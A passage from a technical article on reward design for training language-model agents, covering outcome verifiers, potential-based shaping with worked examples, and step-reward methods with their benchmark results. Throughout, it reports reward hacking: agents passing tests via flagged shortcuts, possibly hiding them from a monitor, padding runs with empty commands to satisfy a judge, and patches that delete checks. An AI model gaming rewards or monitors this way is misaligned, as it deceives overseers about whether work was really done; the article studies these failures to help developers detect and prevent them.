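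| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The agent trained without the monitor scored better on the tests, but more than two-fifths of its passes involved a flagged shortcut, and its rate of clean passes fell sharply late in training. This is good evidence that a fixed set of tests can stop being a useful reward. It is weaker evidence that the scorer has to keep changing, because the team did not include a run with a fixed monitor. The monitor also defined which passes counted as clean, so a pass would count as clean if the agent had learned to hide its shortcut from the monitor.

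The other experiments in the paper don't test the claim directly. The judge that operates web pages replaced judges that the policy had exploited, and it then worked throughout a training run without further changes. For whole software projects, the team built an evaluator agent that inspects and runs the code, and used it to select training examples. A model fine-tuned on 9,139 selected examples scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. Using all 19,050 examples without selection gave 24.8. The gain over random selection shows that the evaluator's scores carry some information, but the experiment didn't test the evaluator against a policy trained to maximize those scores.

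Some fixed rewards remained reliable for as long as researchers tested them. xVerify stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout a run, and Zhang's weak tests for short programs did not make wrong programs more common. The policies were small and their tasks were short, so a stronger agent might have exploited these rewards. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which proves that no program can decide every question about what other programs do, but a reward only has to be right about the attempts at one task. For example, a database query can check whether an order contains two cartridges.

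A fixed reward can also stop being useful once the agent passes every attempt, even if the agent never hacks it. Harder tasks solve that problem, even with the same kind of check. To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to train one agent with a frozen scorer and another with an updated one, then have people who know the tasks judge both agents.

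## Intermediate rewards that leave the goal unchanged

The rewards compared so far score an agent's whole attempt. When a coding agent fails after 50 steps, a final score of 0 does not show which step was wrong.

Long tasks also make success rare. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time and a single mistake ruins the attempt, it succeeds in only 0.5% of attempts. About 96% of groups of eight attempts then contain no success and produce no update. Rewarding progress along the way can help, but a badly chosen step reward can make some other behaviour earn more reward than completing the task.

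### How a bonus can change the goal

Suppose a developer gives the browsing agent a reward of 0.3 for each relevant page it opens and 1 for ordering the right cartridges, with a limit of five actions. Ordering takes all five: opening the product page, setting the quantity, adding the cartridges to the basket, choosing the Leeds address and confirming. An agent that completes the order earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, while an agent that opens five relevant pages and buys nothing earns 1.5.

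In a group of eight with four completed orders and four browsing sessions, the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1. GRPO therefore gives each order an advantage of −1 and each browsing session +1, the reverse of what the original reward would give.

A higher limit does not help if the shop has enough relevant pages. Finishing always takes four actions that open no page, and the agent could earn 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 by using them to open pages instead. Cutting the bonus to 0.2 lowers that figure to 0.8, so an agent that always orders correctly earns more by finishing. But an agent whose orders succeed only half the time earns 0.5 on average from trying, so it still earns more by browsing.

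*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone can't accumulate this way, but it can still change which of two rollouts gets more reward.

In the best-known case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

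OpenAI described a similar failure in 2016 in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing instead of finishing the race, and it scored more points than human players typically did.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a numerical version of the bicycle example. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move in the right direction adds 3. Moving forward and then back therefore yields 2 − 1 = +1, so an agent with unlimited time can collect more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. If each backward move also subtracts 3, the two moves total −2, the same as without the bonus.

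### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this repair in 1999. The developer chooses a potential, a function $\Phi(s)$ that assigns a number to every state, such as an estimate of how close the agent is to finishing. Each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns, on top of the original reward $R$,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. By the theorem, the same policies are best under $R + F$ as under $R$, provided that the potential stays fixed and is zero wherever an episode ends.

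To prove this, add up the extra rewards along a rollout that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$. For three steps, the discounted sum is

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For $T$ steps, the same cancellation gives

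$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi(s_T) = 0$, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy does not choose the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In tasks that never end, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero by itself if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

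The proof holds even for a poorly chosen potential. Suppose the developer of the browsing agent sets $\Phi$ to 0.3 times the number of relevant pages opened so far, with $\gamma = 1$. An agent that opens five pages without completing the order still earns 1.5 for them, but it loses 1.5 when the episode ends, for a total of 0. An agent that opens one page and completes the order gains and then loses 0.3, which leaves its reward of 1 for the order.

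*HarnessMDP* (2026) restates the theorem for language-model agents with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, but its experiments set every potential to zero, so they do not test whether shaping helps.

The theorem also has a converse. If an extra reward does not have the potential form, adding it changes the best policies for some environment and some original reward. Only rewards with the potential form are therefore safe to add in every environment, but other bonuses can be harmless in a particular one. For example, with the limit of five actions, a bonus of 0.1 per page gives 1.1 for the order and 0.5 for browsing, so ordering remains the best policy.

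A developer usually knows something about the environment, for example that an agent cannot confirm an order before choosing an address. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that the converse can still hold when some transitions are impossible, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions can lead to them. Ruling out a few transitions is therefore not enough to make other bonuses safe for every original reward. Other safe forms exist under stronger assumptions about the environment or the reward.

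### Why the potential must end at zero

If the final potential is not zero, it changes the agent's total reward by an amount that can differ between endings. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent chooses between them from a state whose potential is 0, so the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$. The ending with a reward of 0 therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

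The extra reward on the last step has to include the drop in potential to zero. If that step had no extra reward, the agent would keep the potential of the state just before the end. This drop is also needed when the agent runs out of turns, since any state in which a rollout stops counts as an ending. Otherwise, a browsing agent could fill the basket, wait for the time limit and keep the reward for its progress. A state where one rollout stops can still have its usual potential in a rollout that continues.

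*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned model's score for the reasoning as the potential, but sets it to zero at the start instead of at the end, as the condition requires. The extra rewards then add up to the score of the finished response, which varies between responses. The paper presents this as preserving the best policy, but the cancellation proof does not support that conclusion.

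### A three-step example

Suppose the coding agent repairs the date bug in three steps. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has found the faulty line, 0.8 once it has corrected the line and 0 after submission. With $\gamma = 1$, the rewards are:

| Step | Change in potential | Original reward | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty line | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Corrects the line | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
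| Submits, and the tests pass | −0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the tests rejected the patch, the last step would earn −0.8 and the total would be 0. In both cases, the total equals the original reward. GRPO with one advantage per rollout uses only that total, so its updates would be the same as without shaping. A starting potential of 0.25 would not change the updates either, because it would lower every total in the group by 0.25 and GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

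The developer also has to use the same discount factor to compute the step rewards and to sum them. If the step rewards are computed with $\gamma = 0.9$ but added up without discounting, the shaping terms come to 0.45 + 0.22 − 0.80 = −0.13 instead of 0. This error varies by path, so it can change how the algorithm ranks rollouts.

Shaping can therefore affect training only if the algorithm assigns credit by step. In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared credit per rollout with credit per turn, using the same turn rewards for a search agent. The agent got 35.1% exact matches when the rewards were added into one score per rollout and 36.0% when each turn had its own advantage. The difference is small, and the rollout totals still contain some information from the turn rewards because the potential does not end at zero.

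### The advantage of a single step

To assign credit by step, the algorithm needs to know how much each action changed the agent's prospects. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onwards. When the only reward is 1 for success, and there is no discounting, this is simply the probability of success from that state. The action value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The advantage of the step is the difference between them:

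$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

The right-hand side is the expected shaped reward for the step when the potential is the policy's own value function. With this potential, each step's expected shaped reward therefore equals its advantage.

Suppose the coding agent fixes the date bug in a quarter of its attempts, so the value at the start is 0.25. The value rises to 0.5 when the agent finds the faulty line. A correct edit then raises it to 0.8, and a mistyped one lowers it to 0.1.

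| Step | Successful rollout | Failed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty line | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Edits the line | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Submits the patch | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.75 | −0.25 |

Each rollout's total is its reward, 1 or 0, minus the average of 0.25. GRPO computes this same difference before dividing by the standard deviation. When credit is assigned by step, finding the line earns positive credit in both rollouts, and the bad edit receives most of the negative credit.

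Other potentials do not change the true step advantages. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that shaping lowers both $Q^\pi(s,a)$ and $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the difference between them stays the same. They also suggested using an estimate of the best policy's value function as the potential. If the estimate were perfect, a correct step would earn zero on average and a mistake would immediately earn less, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead.

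The developer has to estimate the values. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each mathematical solution at five points, had the model continue several times from each cut, and used the share of correct answers as the estimate. With four continuations, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.25, so noise can easily hide the effect of a single step. For a coding agent, each continuation also requires restoring the files to their state at the cut.

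*TACO* (2026) uses a simpler estimate for agents that call tools. It tests whether the model can answer correctly before and after using a tool, and rewards the change. The method applies this reward within GRPO's normalisation and only approximates the true value. The paper therefore treats the theorem as support for the form of the reward rather than as a guarantee for the whole method. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a potential that falls at the first error in a proof. Because the true value function is unknown, this paper also uses the theorem as a guide to what a good step reward should look like.

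### When every attempt fails

Shaping is less help with groups that contain no success than it first appears. Suppose the algorithm credits each step with all the reward from that step to the end, without discounting. With shaping, the credit for step $t$ is

$$\text{credit}_t = \big(\text{original reward from step } t \text{ onwards}\big) - \Phi(s_t)$$

This potential depends only on the state before the action, so the algorithm subtracts the same amount whichever action the agent takes. This can reduce noise, but it does not change the average direction of the update. If every attempt fails, every action available in that state gets a credit of $-\Phi(s_t)$, and the average update favors none of them. Shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, in which all policies that never succeed are tied.

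An algorithm can learn from failed attempts if it credits each step only with its own reward. Finding the faulty line would then earn +0.5 even if no patch passed. But the theorem covers policies that maximise the total reward, and this algorithm treats each step's reward separately. In the three-step example, submitting a patch earns +0.2 if it passes and −0.8 if it fails. If 70% of the patches pass, the average is −0.1, so training would discourage the agent from submitting, even though submitting is the only way to succeed. A developer who wants to learn from groups without a success has to give up some of the theorem's protection or make the tasks easier.

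### Speed of learning

The theorem covers only which policy is best, so Ng, Harada and Russell tested how shaping affects learning speed. Their agent had to reach the opposite corner of a grid, and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random one otherwise. They estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and set the potential to minus that number. Shaping made learning faster, even when they halved the potential.

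A bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, although the best policy stays the same, according to course slides from Brown University (2024). Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn action values, shaping produces the same updates as starting those values at the potential. This helps explain the slower learning, because the potential acts as a first guess that the agent has to correct if it is bad. The result does not carry over directly to GRPO, which keeps no table of action values.

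A step reward that improves learning per update may still take too much computation to be worthwhile. In the mathematics experiments by Singh and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the reward based on four continuations per cut scored 1.5 points higher than with ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of the generated tokens, and with equal training time the model scored 7.8 points lower than with GRPO.

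### Potentials that change during training

A learned potential usually changes as training goes on. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the best policy stays the same even then. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, spells out the conditions. The potential that the agent gains on arriving in a state must be the same one it loses on leaving. If $\Phi_t$ is the potential in use at step $t$, the extra reward has to be

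$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

Suppose an update raises the potential of having found the faulty line from 0.5 to 0.7, and the developer uses both versions to score the same rollout. The agent gains 0.5 on reaching that state but loses 0.7 on leaving it, so the extra rewards add up to −0.2 instead of 0. The simplest solution is to keep the potential fixed while scoring a batch and update it only between batches. The potential terms then cancel within each rollout. The step rewards still change from one batch to the next, however, and the theorem does not show that learning will be stable.

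Another problem arises if the potential depends on something outside the agent's state, such as the current policy's weights. Bahrpeyma notes that any guarantee then applies to a larger problem that includes this information, and may not hold for the original task. Hu and colleagues' potential depends on two such things, the policy's own probabilities and the group of similar answers that includes the rollout's final answer.

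Other extensions of the theorem have turned out to be wrong. In 2015, researchers published a method for turning any reward into a potential-based one, but others showed in 2022 that it can change the best policy, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes.

### Normalisation and clipping

Many implementations rescale step rewards, which can undo the cancellation. Hu and colleagues, for example, pool all the turn rewards in a group, subtract their mean from each and divide by their standard deviation. The subtraction makes the total depend on a rollout's length. Suppose a group contains two successful rollouts, one of four steps and one of eight, each with a total reward of 1. The mean over the 12 steps is 0.167. Subtracting it from each step's reward gives the shorter rollout a total of +0.33 and the longer one −0.33. The normalisation has added a preference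 for short solutions, which may be welcome but was not part of the reward the developer chose.

Clipping individual rewards can bring back the circling bicycle. If the developer limits each step reward to between −0.5 and +0.5, a failed version of the three-step rollout earns 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 = +0.3. The agent keeps part of the reward for its progress even though the patch failed. It could also correct the line in two steps, undo both steps at once, and earn 0.3 each time it repeats the cycle. (The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO is different, because it does not alter the rewards.)

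Even exact shaping preserves whatever the original reward favours, including its errors, such as a pass for the patch that deletes the date check.

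## Step rewards tested on language-model agents

The shaping theorem restricts the form of a step reward but leaves open where its numbers come from. Researchers who train agents have used five main sources. For the agent that fixes the date bug, they would work like this:

| Source of the signal | What it measures | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test credit | The share of tests that the patch passes | A test suite |
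| Sub-goals checked by a program | Whether the agent has reproduced the error or found the faulty rule | A list of sub-goals and a check for each |
| Comparison from the same state | Which of two edits to the same files led to more passes | Several attempts that reach the same state |
| Estimated chance of success | How much an edit raised the chance of passing the tests | Many finished attempts, or a network trained on them |
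| Process reward model or judge | Whether the edit looks correct and useful | A trained or prompted model |

Most of the methods in this section do not meet the theorem's conditions, so only experiments can show whether agents trained with them still learn the intended task.

### Partial credit for tests

The simplest change is to replace the pass/fail result with the fraction of tests passed, so a patch that passes $m$ of $M$ tests gets a reward of $m/M$. This is still a single score at the end of the attempt, but like a step reward, it can distinguish between failed attempts.

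Using the fraction of tests passed as the reward can favor an agent that does nothing. Suppose the date library has two tests for the bug and eight regression tests, which the original code already passes. An agent that submits the code unchanged earns 0.8. An agent that edits the leap-year rule but doesn't fix the bug and makes one regression test fail earns 0.7. In a group with two attempts of each kind, GRPO assigns an advantage of +1 to the unchanged submissions and −1 to the edited ones. A developer can avoid this by giving credit only for passing tests that the original code fails, and only if the regression tests still pass.

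Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared an all-or-nothing reward with partial credit in *Explore More, Drift Less*, using AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Their Qwen3-14B agent solved 79.5% of the test tasks after training with the all-or-nothing reward, 1.8 percentage points more than with partial credit. Partial credit brought no visible benefit, but they ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

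Partial credit can also make an agent look close to success when it rarely finishes. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on the same codebase. The models often handled single requests, but the best one, Claude Opus 5.5, completed the whole chain in only 18.5% of attempts. If requests were independent, an agent that handled 81% of them would earn an average partial reward of 0.81 but complete a chain of eight, about the average length, only 18.5% of the time. The benchmark counts a task as fully solved only when every request succeeds. Most of its checks also retest earlier work, so an agent generally can't earn credit for a new feature that breaks an old one.

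### Analysis steps checked by a program

A developer who knows which steps a task requires can check them as the agent works. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that test scientific hypotheses by running Python on real datasets. Each task has a hidden graph of required steps, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking its fit. The graph also records which steps must come before others.

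After each turn, a program looks at the code and its output. It accepts the turn if the output provides evidence for exactly one unfinished step whose prerequisites are complete. With $N$ required steps plus the final submission, each accepted turn earns $1/(N+1)$. Their algorithm, DiscoPO, then compares the $G$ attempts in a group turn by turn:

$$A_{k,t} = r_{k,t} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_{i,t}$$

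Here $r_{k,t}$ is the reward of attempt $k$ at turn $t$. With three required steps, an accepted turn earns 0.25. If six of eight attempts earn this on their second turn, the mean is 0.1875, so those six get +0.0625 and the other two get −0.1875. If one of the two spent the turn reading the dataset's documentation and this prevents a mistake later, DiscoPO still gives the turn no credit, because it uses only each turn's own reward.

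Qwen3-14B had a success rate of 32.4% on DataSciBench, a data-science benchmark. Imitating recorded demonstrations raised it to 46.8%, and further training raised it to 49.5% with ordinary GRPO or 56.3% with DiscoPO. That 6.8-point difference is one of the larger gains over outcome-only training in an agent experiment. On DABStep, a benchmark of business data analysis, the trained agent scored only 17.8%, up from 12.4% before training. DeepAnalyze-8B, a smaller model specialised in data analysis, scored 38.9%.

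Because a turn must match exactly one step, an agent that inspects the data, fits the model and checks the fit in a single script earns nothing. Even a correct conclusion earns nothing, because the program rejects the final submission until the agent has received credit for every required step. Xu and colleagues want to reward analysis that builds up evidence and to exclude one-shot shortcuts, but the rule also excludes a competent analyst who works in larger steps.

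### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO), which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no list of sub-goals. It relies on the fact that several attempts at a task often pass through the same state, such as the same shop page with the same basket. For each repeated state, the algorithm collects the actions that the agents took there and the return $R_i$ that followed each one, meaning the discounted reward from that step to the end. It then compares those returns with one another and adds the result to the usual advantage of the whole rollout:

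$$A_i = A_i^{\text{rollout}} + \omega\,\frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{sd}(R)}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover only the actions taken from that state, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the comparison.

Suppose two of eight attempts to buy the printer cartridges succeed. Four attempts reach the checkout with the right basket. Two of these choose the Leeds office and succeed, while the other two keep the default address and fail. Ignoring discounting, the four returns are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the comparison gives +1 to choosing Leeds and −1 to keeping the default. With $\omega = 1$, the totals are 1.73 + 1 = +2.73 for choosing Leeds and −0.58 − 1 = −1.58 for keeping the default.

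This credit still comes from the final check, so there is no separate step scorer for the policy to exploit. However, if every attempt fails, every return is zero and the comparison adds nothing. The method also needs states to repeat. Web pages often repeat, but two coding agents rarely have the same files and history after a few commands. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to methods that depend on very similar attempts.

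### Grouping steps by their purpose

Wang and colleagues compare steps that serve the same purpose, even when the steps start from different states. Their agent first explores the task and writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing a bug, implementing a fix and testing it. A language model translates the plan into Lean, a programming language designed for checking proofs, and adds the conditions that must hold when each stage ends. After the attempt, a language model assigns each step to a stage, and the system checks those conditions.

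The checking is only partly formal. Lean and Python check the conditions that code can decide, and a language model judges the rest. When another model reviewed 1,200 training attempts, it found errors in 4.8% of the stage verdicts, 6.2% of the assignments to stages and 8.0% of the translated conditions. Exact step checks are easier in controlled environments. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is part of a line of work that uses symbolic or algorithmic checkers, but Wang and colleagues point out that each checker is specific to its task.

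Lean4AgenticRL combines the final test result with the stage verdict. Each step receives one of four rewards:

| | Stage meets its conditions | Stage does not |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt passes the tests | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The attempt fails the tests | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A program also checks for padding, such as running the same command three times in a row or printing a fixed message. It caps the reward for such a step at −1, even in a successful attempt. The stage rewards apply only when no attempt in the group passes or at least 75% do. In other groups, where the test results provide a stronger signal, every step gets 1 if the attempt passes and −1 if it fails.

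When every attempt fails, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the effect of the stage verdict, despite its small weight, just as it magnifies small gaps in a classifier's scores. For example, if half the steps in a stage receive a reward of −0.8 and half receive −1.2, their advantages are +1 and −1.

The full training runs produced these results:

| Benchmark | 9B before | 9B after | 27B before | 27B after |
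|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.0% | 64.2% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 19.3% | 32.8% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16.1% | 29.5% | 69.6% | 77.3% |

Wang and colleagues ran shorter comparisons with the 9B model to separate the effect of the stage rewards from that of ordinary reinforcement learning on test results, which the table doesn't do. On software tasks, outcome-only GRPO improved for 15 training steps, then fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20. Lean4AgenticRL kept improving and reached 56.0% after 30 steps. On terminal tasks, it passed GRPO's best result within the first 30 of 80 steps. These comparisons count training steps, not the computation that the annotating models used. The GRPO baseline may also have been poorly tuned, since it collapsed so early on software tasks.

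### Estimating the chance of success

AgentPRM, which Choudhury introduced in 2025, trains a network to estimate the agent's chance of success after each step. (A 2026 method by Xi and colleagues has the same name.) The policy attempts the tasks many times. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the algorithm averages the final rewards of the attempts that continued from there. The network $Q$ learns to predict this average, $\hat{q}$, by minimising

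$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat{q}\,\log Q(s,a) - (1-\hat{q})\,\log\big(1 - Q(s,a)\big)$$

If three of four attempts pass after a certain edit to the leap-year rule, $\hat{q}$ is 0.75, and the loss is lowest when the network also predicts 0.75. The policy then trains to prefer actions with high predicted values, and the cycle repeats with new attempts. Unlike GiGPO, the network can score a state that no other attempt has reached, but that score can be wrong, and the policy could learn to exploit the error.

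Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, consider it impractical to sample enough continuations when each one takes dozens of turns. Reusing a network trained on another agent's attempts would avoid this sampling, but their results suggest that such networks transfer poorly. They tested a critic from the OpenHands project that had learned to predict test results from unfinished attempts. It read the first 20 to 80 steps of eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task and picked one. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chosen attempts passed 57.8% to 60.4% of the time, depending on how much the critic had read, compared with 58.6% for random choice. For Qwen 3.6 27B, they passed 63.4% to 64.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for random choice.

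### Credit from the model's own answers

For questions without a known answer, Hu and colleagues use the policy's own answers as the target. They sample several attempts at a question and group final answers that mean the same thing. Each group's weight depends on how many attempts it contains and on how well the retrieved documents support its answer. A turn then earns credit if it makes the attempt's eventual answer more likely:

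$$r_t = w\,\big(\log p_t - \log p_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the answer's group, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to reference answers from that group after turn $t$. If $w = 0.5$ and a search raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the turn earns $0.5 \times \log 4 = 0.69$. The method adds $w$ as a reward on the last turn.

This calculation does not use the correct answer, so if six of eight attempts share a mistake, the searches that led to it may receive the most credit. The document weighting can correct this, but only if the documents support the right answer.

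Hu and colleagues compared this method with others on seven question-answering benchmarks that require search. The table gives average exact-match scores for two sizes of Qwen3:

| Reward | Needs correct answers | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | Yes | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Each turn's effect on the correct answer's probability (IGPO) | Yes | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| Match with the most common answer (TTRL) | No | 34.4% | 37.4% |
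| Frequency of the answer's group (EMPO) | No | 35.3% | 37.7% |
| Turn credit from the model's own answers | No | 36.0% | 38.8% |

Without correct answers, turn credit scored about a point higher than the better alternative at each model size. With correct answers, it made almost no difference for the 4B model and added 1.3 points for the 8B model. The case for turn rewards is weaker when the developer can reliably check the final answer, at least for question-answering tasks with short searches.

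### Judging an attempt before it ends

Long attempts take a lot of computation even when a program can check the result, so Yao and colleagues stop each coding attempt after 40 turns and have a judge predict its final reward. This saves computation but does not show which turn helped, because every turn in the unfinished attempt gets the same score.

GPT-5.6 Sol first compares older attempts at each training task with their test results and writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that task. During training, a judge scores unfinished attempts against the rubric. For the date bug, the criteria might be reproducing the error (weight 1), finding the leap-year rule (weight 3) and trying nearby dates after the edit (weight 2). An agent that meets only the first two scores (1 + 3)/6 = 0.67. To avoid magnifying tiny gaps between scores, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean but does not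 divide by the standard deviation, and it discards groups in which the judge sees no clear difference.

The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on 200 others, using three different splits:

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Full attempts, scored by tests | 49.7% |
| Full attempts, scored by tests, but learning only from the first 40 turns | 49.8% |
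| Attempts stopped at 40 turns, scored by the judge | 51.6% |

The judge's lead of 1.9 points is small, and the published error margins cover only variation between evaluations, not between training runs. At an earlier checkpoint, when all runs had trained for the same number of steps, training with the judge had used 52.7% fewer tokens. That figure includes the judge's tokens but not the work of writing the rubrics, which required finished attempts and test results for every training task. The saving is therefore greatest when a developer already has such records or trains repeatedly on the same tasks.

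The judge's ranking matched the test results in only 60.9% of 21,938 pairs of attempts during training. The judge may still have helped because it gave a signal more often. Training with tests discarded 34.3% of groups because their rewards were all equal, while training with the judge discarded 9.9%. Some of the disagreement may also be legitimate, since an agent can work well for 40 turns and then spoil the patch.

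### When outcome-only training is enough

Pu and colleagues argue that step rewards often compensate for two faults in outcome-only training. When groups are small, hard tasks produce too few successes to learn from, and repeated updates on a small set of tasks make the policy less varied until it stops exploring. Their method, CANOPY, addresses both faults without step rewards.

To choose a group size, they first estimate how often the starting policy solves the hardest tasks. If that rate is $p$ and the developer wants a share $\tau$ of groups to contain a success, the group needs about

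$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-\tau)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. With $p = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.8$, that is 32. At $p = 0.01$ it is about 160, and if the policy never succeeds, no group is large enough.

They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks, without demonstrations, in groups of 32. The share of test tasks solved rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. Allowing more turns and a longer context at test time raised it to 83.2%. They then retrained the agent with one change at a time:

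| Change to the training | Effect on test tasks solved, in points |
|---|---|
| Give partial credit for tests | −1.8 |
| Average the loss within each attempt first, which gives long attempts less weight per token | −5.4 |
| Remove the hardest tasks | −6.0 |
| Remove the KL penalty | −7.0 |
| Use groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| Make two updates from each batch instead of one | −17.4 |

These are single runs. The small groups also used only a quarter as many attempts, so that result mixes the effect of group size with that of less training data. The pattern still supports the view that how attempts are collected and used can matter more than a finer-grained reward.

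CANOPY needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds on the hard tasks. It must also be practical to run many attempts, since 90 updates of 2,880 attempts each add up to 259,200 attempts of up to 50 turns. The developer also has to keep infrastructure failures out of the reward. Pu and colleagues removed attempts that ended because a server crashed, but gave a reward of 0 to those that failed because the agent wrote an endless loop.

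Finally, the outcome check has to be sound. Abrich points out that CANOPY's training tasks include the dinner task, whose tests miss duplicate payment requests. ProCredit, a 2026 method from Ma and colleagues, also trains on 90 AppWorld tasks and takes its rewards from the tests. Larger groups and more precise credit can't correct errors that those tests miss.

The approach also worked for software repair. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on real issues in groups of 16, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. Attempts that produced no usable patch received −0.2 instead of 0, so the reward was not purely pass or fail. The outcome-only baseline in the Lean4AgenticRL experiment used the same model and was also trained on SWE-rebench, but lost its gains within 20 steps. The two experiments used different agent software and settings, but the contrast shows how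 much a step reward's apparent benefit can depend on the quality of the baseline.

Pu and colleagues did not test a turn-level method such as GiGPO or DiscoPO in their set-up. Their results show that an agent can learn long tasks without step rewards, but good step rewards might still help. The case for step rewards is strongest when CANOPY's conditions do not hold, especially when the policy almost never succeeds or each attempt uses a lot of resources.

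### How step rewards mislead

The clearest failures of process reward models come from mathematics. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers used such a model's score as the entire reward. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 71.11% to 31.16% while the reward kept rising. Using the score only for groups of answers that contained no correct one avoided this failure.

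In another study, researchers trained a policy against a process reward model and then rephrased its solutions. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward. Much of what the policy had learned was therefore wording that the reward model scored highly. The same survey reports that a process reward model that had resisted direct attacks was still hacked during training.

Agents can fake progress through actions as well as words. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for padding from Lean4AgenticRL, the policy learned to satisfy the judge with empty commands. For example, one stage condition requires repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, and an agent can appear to meet it by repeatedly running the same test without changing anything. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, and the success rate after 30 steps was 49.4%, compared with 56.0% when the penalty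 was included. The penalty works because a program can recognise these specific patterns, so it would not catch an agent that makes a different pointless edit each time.

### Testing a proposed step reward

Before training, a developer should check whether an agent can earn the reward without making progress. Scripted attempts are enough to test this, such as submitting the original code, repeating a harmless command, or writing a confident plan and stopping. If any of these scores higher than a genuine attempt that fails, GRPO will reinforce it in groups where no attempt succeeds. If the reward depends on a judge, the developer can also rephrase the agent's messages without changing its commands and check that the score stays about the same.

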